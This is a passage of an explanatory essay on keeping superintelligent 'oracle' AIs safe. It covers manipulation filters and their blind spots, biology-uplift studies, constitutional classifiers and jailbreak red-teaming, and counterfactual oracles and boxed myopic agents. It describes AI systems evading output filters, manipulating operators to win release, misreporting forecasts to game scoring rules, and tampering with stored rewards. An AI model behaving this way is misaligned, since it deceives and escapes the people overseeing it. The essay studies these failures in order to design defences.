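If a developer had used the same kind of judge as an output filter, which blocks answers that look harmful, more than nine in ten responses from the AI with only a hidden goal would have passed in the policy studies. That AI still persuaded 46% of its opponents, compared with 31% for the cards. An AI that learned to avoid the eight cues would therefore get through the filter and, on this evidence, be almost as persuasive.

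Even the responses without cues don't meet Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion, which requires transparent goals, so the filter wouldn't necessarily be right to pass them. The AI's goal was hidden. In the finance studies, participants believed they were testing an investment platform, but the AI was pushing one of the funds. The outcome measures can't show whether the persuasion was honest, because they count every change of mind, whatever caused it. A filter that checks only the answer can't detect the speaker's purpose, and the same sentences might be fair from a declared salesman but manipulative from a supposedly neutral adviser.

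It also doesn't account for who is reading. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a difference in outcomes. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health studies, although their existing views strengthened less often. The researchers adapted the topics to each country, so the topics varied as well as the readers, but a result from one population is clearly a poor guide to another.

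The judge was also unreliable on difficult cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be hard. This was partly because people disagreed about these cases too. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between experts and laypeople was −0.05 on a small sample, and agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15. If people can't agree on which sentences are manipulative, it is hard to decide what a filter should block.

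Reading the text is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, can happen before anyone sees the answer, and catches crude attempts at manipulation. If an oracle tries to make its operator feel guilty, that is a useful warning even if the attempt fails.

### Testing on people instead

The alternative is to measure how answers affect people, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but this is expensive. Their nine studies covered only one model, and only in text. Results for one topic did not predict results for another, so the researchers recommend testing wherever people are likely to use the model. Even then, such tests measure the model's general tendencies and cannot show that any particular answer is free of manipulation.

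Operators of an oracle need to assess the specific answer they have received. They could show it to test readers first, but those readers might fall for the same argument and vouch for it. A better test would compare the decisions of people who read the answer with those of people who saw only the underlying data. This would show how much the answer influenced its readers, but not whether it moved them towards the truth.

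Ethics also limits these trials, because researchers may not deliberately cause volunteers serious harm. The campaign groups, funds and supplements in the DeepMind studies were all fictitious, and participants stood to lose a few pounds at most. The researchers had to deceive participants about this, and explained the deception afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz. Such low stakes make the results hard to extrapolate, as they did with the AI-box games.

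Simulated participants avoid the ethical problem but don't behave like real ones. When a language model played the participant, the share of responses containing a cue more than doubled in both conditions, to 64.5% and 22.3%.

### Rules on harmful manipulation

OpenAI treated its flattering update as a fault in how a model behaves, while Google DeepMind's rules address what a model is capable of. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities call for extra safeguards. The addition covers models that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) called this threshold "exploratory" when it announced the results of the nine studies.

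The version now in force, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets alert thresholds meant to warn before a model becomes that capable. It also adds a lower tier of "tracked" abilities for some risks, but not for manipulation. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but criticises it for relying on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

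The framework fits an oracle badly. It classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person exploits the model to harm others, but an oracle might manipulate people for its own ends. For misuse risks, the framework requires safeguards on how people use the model only when the company releases it externally, but the first people to read an oracle's answers would probably be the developer's staff. A separate section on misalignment covers high-risk internal use, but its thresholds concern stealth and the ability to do AI research, not persuasion.

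The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives manipulation more weight. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, manipulation is one of four risks that companies must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must write scenarios of how each could come about. They must also keep reducing the risks until they are acceptable. But the code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, and the people who drafted its safety chapter wrote in *AI Act Documents* that they expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

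Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and the code both define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The Act bans subliminal techniques, for example, only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A company could hardly show that it meets this standard by counting cues, since cue counts did not predict results in the policy studies. It would need trials on people, and no ethical trial can set out to cause significant harm.

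## Answers that are true and dangerous: biology questions and output filters

The trials on persuasion and manipulation dealt with answers that might mislead people. The poison recipe in the cancer drug example is dangerous because it is correct, which makes it an information hazard.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. Four of his types could all turn up in a school shortly before an exam:

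- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the answer key.
- An idea hazard needs no details. Once pupils realise that the teacher reuses old questions, they can work out the rest themselves.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already available. Last year's paper has been in the library for months, but pupils start reading it when the teacher warns them not to.
- A template hazard comes from an example that people can copy. An older pupil who charms teachers into extending deadlines shows younger ones how to do it, perhaps without meaning to.

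Data hazards are probably the easiest to catch by inspecting an answer, because the details have to appear in it, but an idea may fit into one sentence. Bostrom notes that just showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it, so even a "yes" from an oracle could be hazardous. Refusals are also risky, because someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable, and an oracle that refuses only the dangerous questions reveals which ones are dangerous.

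Bostrom left open how common these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, which are very large in medicine and biology. He did not argue for secrecy in general.

### Why better accuracy makes this worse

Greater accuracy makes a dangerous recipe more useful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions an AI must meet to help a non-expert do something that normally takes an expert. Its answers must be reliably accurate, because a non-expert usually can't check them. It must help with the vast majority of the questions. And it must give specific details rather than general knowledge.

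A small improvement in an oracle's reliability can greatly increase a beginner's chance of success. Suppose a beginner has to get 20 steps right, takes each step from the oracle, and cannot recognise a wrong answer. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, all 20 will be right about 12% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all 20 will be right about 82% of the time, so the beginner is nearly seven times as likely to succeed. Real beginners can repeat a failed step, which reduces the difference, but they still have to notice that it failed.

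Developers can't solve the problem of true but dangerous answers by making the oracle less accurate in general, because doctors who want a cancer drug also need every step to be right.

### The power that answers give their owner

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recognised in 2012 that an oracle would give great power to whoever controls it. A company could ask which shares to buy and how to get every valuable patent before its rivals. A government could ask how to disable another country's defences. These uses could do harm even if the oracle stayed contained, answered truthfully and had no goals of its own. Their advice about which questions to ask would help only if the oracle's owner followed it.

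Bostrom's typology covers both cases. He calls information an enemy hazard when it makes an enemy more dangerous, and a competitiveness hazard when it strengthens a rival who may intend no harm. He also observes that military secrets tend to leak, so a country that races ahead in weapons research may later have to fight against its own inventions. A group with the only oracle might have the same problem, since its rivals could learn from its results or build their own.

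In a later online debate, one participant went further, claiming that letting several organisations use an oracle for any significant time would end in catastrophe, and that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already knew this. On this view, the real question is whether a group that had the only oracle for about six months could use it to make the world safe. Another participant objected that the published papers discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left readers thinking that successful containment would be enough. The reply was that researchers had good reason not to advertise such a plan, because it sounds like a request to let them run the world.

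The claim about catastrophe assumes that the answers would be powerful enough for one reckless or hostile owner to do irreparable damage. That is plausible for a superintelligence but hard to establish in advance. It is difficult to dispute the more modest claim that perfect containment would protect people from the machine but not from its owner.

Hundreds of millions of people can ask today's chatbots questions, so developers try to control which answers people get. They have put the most effort into controlling answers about dangerous biology.

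### Do AI answers help beginners?

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score doesn't show whether a beginner could get useful answers from the model and act on them. Researchers call the help people get from AI "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

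*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested uplift on written and computer-based tasks, with no laboratory work. ("Dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm.) Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout. The tasks came from eight sets, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

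Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may understate what experts can do. The models often did better alone than beginners did using them, which suggests that the beginners weren't getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

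In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a real laboratory, which together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody showed them how to do the experiments. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people at most or covered only short tasks.

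Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, although chance could explain the gap (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

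The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this sort 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and users.

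The AI helped so little partly because it gave wrong answers. When participants had to choose genetic material and reagents, the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the others but were no better at requesting the right materials. Manual skill was another obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

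So models that greatly improved beginners' answers on paper had a much smaller effect in the laboratory. This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but the effect was small partly because those models made mistakes, and newer models make fewer. We can also infer little from the trial about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and can recognise many wrong answers.

Developers' assessments have become more worrying since then. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of making a biological weapon (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By August, Anthropic had concluded that its Claude Fable 5 model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious person, according to NDTV Profit's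 *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*.

### A filter trained on written rules

If a model can give dangerous information, its developer can train it to refuse certain questions. But people find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round this training. Some developers therefore add output filters. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which Sharma and colleagues developed, are among the best documented.

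The developers first write a list of rules, called a constitution, describing what the model may and may not discuss. In their chemistry example, the permitted categories include common medications and school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include obtaining restricted chemicals. Next, a language model without safety training writes large numbers of questions and answers in each category. Other programs translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary these examples. The developers then train two more language models on the labelled examples, one to judge questions and one to judge answers. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and repeat the process.

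The second of these models judges each answer while it is still being written. After each new token, or small piece of text, the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. Training penalises wrong estimates at every point in the text, so the filter learns to recognise a harmful answer before it is complete. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

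Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, with prizes of up to $15,000. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. This kind of attack would best meet the three conditions for helping a non-expert. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But this version refused far more harmless questions than later ones did.

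Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that uses less computing power. A small program first checks every exchange by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text. It passes anything suspicious to a stronger filter, which reads the question and answer together because an answer such as "about forty minutes" means nothing without its question. The table uses figures from Anthropic.

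| | First filter | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | Question and answer separately | Internal activations, then question and answer together |
| Attacks | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the filter | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% of harmless queries |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

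Anthropic acknowledges that attackers found one universal jailbreak against the first filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of attacks on the successor filter, no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The two results come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

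Because dangerous questions are rare, a filter that wrongly refuses only 0.05% of harmless queries can still block far more harmless queries than dangerous ones. If it receives a million harmless queries and ten dangerous ones, and stops all ten, it will also stop about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of the queries it blocks will be harmless.

Those people are also likely to work mostly in a few professions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology filter that passed flagged questions to another model. It rewrote the rules over several weeks, and in tests the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions. Patients asking about symptoms and clinicians interpreting laboratory results gained the most. But NDTV Profit reports that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unavailable for some drug development. The doctors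 who wanted a new cancer drug would probably be turned away. Anthropic hopes to serve such researchers through "trusted access", which means checking who is asking as well as what they ask.

An oracle would be harder to filter. People write the filter's rules, and a superintelligence's most dangerous answer might involve an idea that none of them had thought of. The tests also covered only people trying to misuse an obedient model, not a model with its own reasons for getting something past the filter. Reading internal activations might help against such a model, but the attack tests don't show whether it would. Whether any program could recognise every harmful answer is a separate mathematical question.

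### When harmless answers add up

Filters usually judge one answer or one conversation, but people can learn something dangerous from many answers that are each harmless. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) propose judging safety by what a reader could infer from all the answers together, rather than by whether any single answer contains forbidden material.

Suppose a company with 1,024 employees holds a staff lottery and wants to keep the winner's name secret. Somebody asks a series of questions, such as whether the winner works in sales or joined before 2020, and each reply rules out half of the remaining employees. No single reply identifies the winner, but after ten replies only one name is left. One way to measure the leakage is log₂(p₁/p₀), where p₀ is the probability the questioner gave to the true answer at the start and p₁ is the probability afterwards.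 Here, each reply leaks one bit, and all ten leak log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

The company could set a strict limit of two bits in total. The questioner's chance of naming the winner could then rise from 1 in 1,024 to at most 4 in 1,024. But the system could answer only two such questions, even for a payroll clerk who needed five of the facts to fill in a tax form. It would also have to keep a record of what it had revealed, and possibly to whom.

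Glukhov and colleagues proved that every defence that limits leakage in this way also reduces usefulness to some degree. The loss is likely to be large in biology, where one fact about how a virus enters a cell may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker. A limit that doesn't depend on who is asking restricts both equally.

Anthropic's experience suggests that this problem arises in practice. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 in which researchers sought help with potentially dangerous biology. In one, the filter flagged a request to draft a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that people rarely ask outright for a weapon, and that the danger comes from specialised help given a little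 at a time. Anthropic banned some accounts and restricted other suspicious ones to older, less capable models. These measures deal with a user's whole record, which a filter reading one answer can't do. But Anthropic stressed that intent is hard to judge, because people developing vaccines and treatments often use the same methods. It did not name the scientists involved, partly because naming them might have harmed legitimate work.

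### Checking the order for DNA

Another safeguard comes after the answer. A protein design is only text until somebody makes the DNA that codes for it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the design came from an oracle, a chatbot or a textbook, or on how many conversations led to it.

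AI could weaken this check by proposing proteins that might work like known dangerous ones but have sequences the software does not recognize. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. The programs missed some variants, so the researchers worked with the developers to improve the programs before publishing. The improved programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

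The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the designs would have been harmful. The remaining 3% could matter a great deal if even a few would work. Some suppliers don't screen orders, and screening can't catch a poison made by ordinary chemistry or an idea that requires no DNA. Still, it is a useful second check, because someone with a dangerous answer must also get past a company that never saw the conversation.

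The study was itself an information hazard. Other scientists needed its data and methods to check the findings and improve the software, but the same material could have helped someone avoid detection. The researchers published the main results and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that reviews each applicant's identity and purpose and grants access in tiers based on how hazardous the material is. This makes the work harder for outsiders to check, but it avoids a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. An oracle's operators could handle some of its answers in the same way if they recognised which ones were dangerous.

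### Holding models back in late 2026

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. In the same essay, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models until it could improve its misuse filters. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is separate from the company's six-week delay in training its next model (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

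Anthropic had reported that its second filter let through fewer attacks than anything else it had tested. But a filter that is good enough for one model may not be for the next. If one answer in a thousand gets through, that answer is more dangerous from a more accurate model, for the same reason that accuracy helped the beginner with 20 steps.

A pause in general release keeps dangerous answers from the public, but the developer can still ask the questions. According to Johnson, Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it gave outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, access to its models similar to its own staff's. Amodei wants legislation to require some such precautions, but Anthropic adopted these voluntarily, and the owner of a more powerful oracle might choose not to.

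## Removing the reward for influence: the counterfactual oracle and the boxed myopic agent

Output filters inspect an answer after an oracle has written it. Developers could also change what they reward the oracle for, so that it gains nothing from its answers' effects on people. The counterfactual oracle and the boxed myopic agent both take this approach to try to fix a problem with rewards that depend on what happens after people read an answer. The simplest example of such a reward is one for accurate forecasts.

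Forecasts can be self-fulfilling, like the one that made investors abandon a new drug. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that a respected oracle could bankrupt a company by predicting that it will fail within a week. An oracle rewarded for accuracy gets the same reward whether it causes the bankruptcy or only foresees it.

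### Why a reward for accuracy can backfire

The usual way to reward forecasts is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster's best strategy is to report its true expectation. One such rule penalises the squared error, giving a score of −(F − o)² when the forecast is o and the true value is F. Suppose a forecaster thinks a share price is equally likely to end at 4 or at 8. Its best forecast is the average, 6, which misses by 2 either way, for a penalty of 4. A forecast of 8 would be right half the time but miss by 4 otherwise, for an average penalty of 8.

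In general, the expected penalty is the variance of F, which measures how unpredictable F is, plus the squared distance between the forecast and F's true average. A forecaster can normally reduce only the distance, but if people act on the forecast, it can also reduce the variance by choosing a forecast that makes F more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability p, readers react in a way that makes the actual probability

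p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because making any one of them causes a run to have that probability. The table shows the squared penalty calculated from this formula, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
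| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Predicting that a run is certain gets the smallest penalty, even though the prediction is slightly false and almost guarantees the run. The honest forecast of 10% would probably save the bank but gets a larger penalty.

Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which only one forecast is honest and a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring forecast was about as wrong as one that overstates one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understates another's by the same amount.

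For yes-or-no questions, a developer can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as desired, but the stakes then become extremely uneven. A human expert might have to earn millions for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can keep the error arbitrarily small.

A system would exploit this weakness only if something connected its influence to its success. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways that could happen. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one it expects to score best. Economic competition might favour models whose forecasts come true, whatever the reason. Even a model trained entirely on past events, which it could not affect, might start to use its influence once people act on its forecasts. A model that only fits patterns in old data may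 never do any of this, but it would be hard to confirm that a very capable model works that way.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their solution a counterfactual oracle. Each time someone asks a question, a random device determines whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people do see it, but only after the system has given the oracle a reward of zero and switched it off. Occasionally there is an erasure event, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it and later scores it against what happened in the world.

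Let E be the erasure event, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. With F as the quantity in question, o as the oracle's answer and S as a proper scoring rule, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

When people read the answer, I_E is 0, so nothing that happens afterwards can raise the reward. The oracle therefore does best by choosing the o with the highest expected score given E. When E happens, nobody has read o, so o can't affect F. The scoring rule then works as it should, and the best answer is the expected value of F given E, which is what the oracle expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

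Erasures can be rare, because their probability multiplies the expected reward of every possible answer by the same amount and so doesn't change which answer is best. But rarer erasures slow the oracle's learning. If one answer in 100 is erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle's abilities. In their model, at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and the oracle can find it. An ordinary oracle that valued release above everything else would print that answer. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to, because it gets no reward if people read the answer, and an unread answer can't lead anyone to release the oracle.

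Everitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their analysis, a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. An ordinary oracle has an incentive to influence the world, because the state of the world determines whether its answer was correct, and it has the means, because its answer affects the world. A counterfactual oracle never has both at once. When people read its answer, its reward is always zero, so no arrow leads from the world to the reward. When nobody reads the answer, no arrow leads from the answer to the world.

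A diagram like this is reliable only if its arrows are accurate. The scoring system still reads an erased answer, so a cleverly written answer might exploit a bug in that system. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate it. Restricting the answer to a single number would make such an attack much harder.

The oracle must also care only about the current question. If it valued rewards on later questions, it could use an answer that people read to gain control of the scoring system before the next erasure. The argument also assumes that the oracle pursues exactly the reward its developers set. Training might instead produce a system that tries to be right whether or not anyone reads its answers, and that system would again gain from self-fulfilling forecasts.

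### A forecast of 6 or of 10.5

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with imaginary companies whose profits depend partly on the oracle's forecasts. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If people read one, the company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast was too low. Publishing 7.8 would raise the profit to 8.88, so that forecast would also be too low.

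The forecast equals the profit only at 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would therefore settle at 10.5, which would raise the company's profit by 75%, whereas the counterfactual oracle forecasts 6.

The experiment used 26 such companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. A small neural network learned to forecast each company's profit, with feedback only when its forecast was erased. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's plot, the error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published forecasts did not, because the network kept predicting what the profit would be without a forecast. By the formula, when a forecast is published, a perfectly trained network would underestimate the company's profit by 30% of what it would have been without one, which leaves a mean squared error of about 19.

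The experiment shows that a network trained with this reward learns the intended quantity. It doesn't test the safety argument, because a network that small could not have planned to manipulate anyone, whatever its reward.

The climb from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 also resembles a different remedy that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, in which developers repeatedly move the forecast towards the last outcome while treating that outcome as fixed. The forecast can then settle on a value that confirms itself, although the system was never rewarded for choosing that value over another. (The Scientist AI proposal also relies on training without reward for consequences.) But where the forecast settles can depend on the first guess. In the bank example, a first guess below 60% drifts down to 10%, while one above 60% drifts up to 90%. The bank's survival would therefore depend on an arbitrary starting point,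 even though no one intended a run.

### Questions the counterfactual oracle handles badly

The oracle can learn only from questions that a machine can score. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, somebody still has to test the treatment after an erasure, and the result has to reach the scoring system. The doctors looking for a cancer drug could ask how many patients in a planned trial will be alive in five years. A request for a new molecule would be much harder to score, because after an erasure machines would have to make and test the molecule without anyone learning what it was. The test would also give the unread answer a physical effect on the world.

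An erasure also leaves people without an answer they may badly want, and they must not ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the first oracle might predict that they would. It would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and the influence the design was meant to exclude would return. The operators therefore have to go without answers even to urgent questions. If they would break the rule in an emergency, a sufficiently clever oracle would account for that from the start.

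Even a correct answer from a counterfactual oracle can mislead people who forget that it describes a world where nobody reads it. An investor who reads that the company will make 6 will be wrong if everyone else reads it too. The problem is worse when a forecast works as a warning. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise, which prompts governments to prevent the cases through social distancing or vaccination. A counterfactual oracle would report how many cases to expect if nobody read the warning. That would help a government decide whether to act, but it would be a poor guide to how many hospital beds the country will need once the government has acted.

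*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a counterfactual oracle that never has to withhold an answer. The system learns a model of the real world, then builds an imaginary version in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best forecast the imaginary world and displays it in the real one.

The system may never have observed what people do when they see a blank screen, yet it has to predict this. Erasing some answers for real gives it that experience. Without real erasures, Holtman suggests, the system could learn from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, since those answers told them nothing about the present one. No answers are then lost, but the forecast depends on how well the system extrapolates. A second oracle would still be a problem, because the people in the imaginary world might consult it.

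### Forecasting the result of each decision

People often want to know what will happen if they do act on a forecast. They can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to distancing, which prevents the cases, while a low one leaves them to occur. But a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does. Conditional forecasts work when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

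Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to mislead, however, because the forecaster can influence which decision people make. Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to a choice between two drugs. Drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 25%. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports honestly, the doctors choose A, and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely reports that A cures only 20%, they choose B. Three-quarters of patients on B stay ill, so the result is easier to predict and the expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody discovers the lie because no patient receives A.

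Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this way even when a correct conditional forecast exists. One of their remedies is to score a forecast by its distance from the probabilities it brings about. Every self-confirming forecast then scores equally well, so an oracle has no reason to prefer a predictable disaster. But estimating that distance requires more than one outcome under the same forecast, which is impossible for a one-time event such as the failure of a particular bank.

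Hudson makes forecasters compete instead. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus its rivals' average score, so the rewards always add up to zero. If two forecasters steer the doctors towards a more predictable drug, both scores rise and the difference between them stays the same.

Competition also gives each forecaster a reason to correct the lie. Suppose both report that A cures 20%, and the doctors act on the most favourable forecast they receive for each drug. If one forecaster tells the truth instead, the doctors choose A and that forecaster scores about 0.22 more than its rival on average. Hudson proved that once no forecaster can gain by changing its own report, the doctors choose the best drug and every forecaster reports honestly on it. No other kind of scoring rule achieves this without building in preferences about the outcomes.

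In a small simulation with eight possible actions, Hudson compared this competition with ordinary training. Ordinarily trained models became very accurate about the actions people chose, partly by steering people towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and their users stopped benefiting from further training. Models that competed kept improving on both measures. Competition also removed much of the steering from models that had already learned it.

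The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, and nobody has yet shown that the method works in a realistic setting. The list of decisions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, which leaves a forecaster free to influence the choice of dish. A longer list needn't take much longer to search, because the professor can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

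### Sealing the questioner in with the machine

Automatic scoring works for profits and case numbers but not for a persuasive argument or a promising research plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, which limits each answer to a few bits, lets people judge the answers they read. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, also let a person judge the answers, but they allow long ones. They protect the outside world by shutting that person in a room with the machine.

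The machine is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. An operator enters the room and the door locks. The operator types requests, reads the replies on a screen and gives each one a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the system sets all remaining rewards to zero and ends the session before the door opens. There is also a time limit. The computer has no connection to the outside, and the room is meant to block every known way for information to get out.

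"Myopic" means that BoMAI chooses its replies only to maximise the reward in the current session. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then every reward for that session is fixed, so gaining money or power outside the room would not increase that reward. A machine that pursued reward over a long period might take over the world to secure its supply. BoMAI may still have large effects on the world through what the operator remembers, but it has no reason to aim for them.

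To learn how to do its job, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its replies for a whole session. It does this more often when it expects to learn more, and the frequency falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, and Cohen and colleagues do not count the humans as a safety measure.

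The simple argument has a gap, because the rewards stay in a computer's memory after the session ends. BoMAI might model its reward as whatever number the memory ends up holding, instead of the number the operator typed. Both models fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If BoMAI used the first model, it could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

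Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during a session. A theory in which only the room matters can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A theory in which outside events affect the reward has to model those events too, which should take more memory. If a theory needs ℓ units of memory, BoMAI multiplies its initial weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra units cut a theory's weight about a thousandfold.

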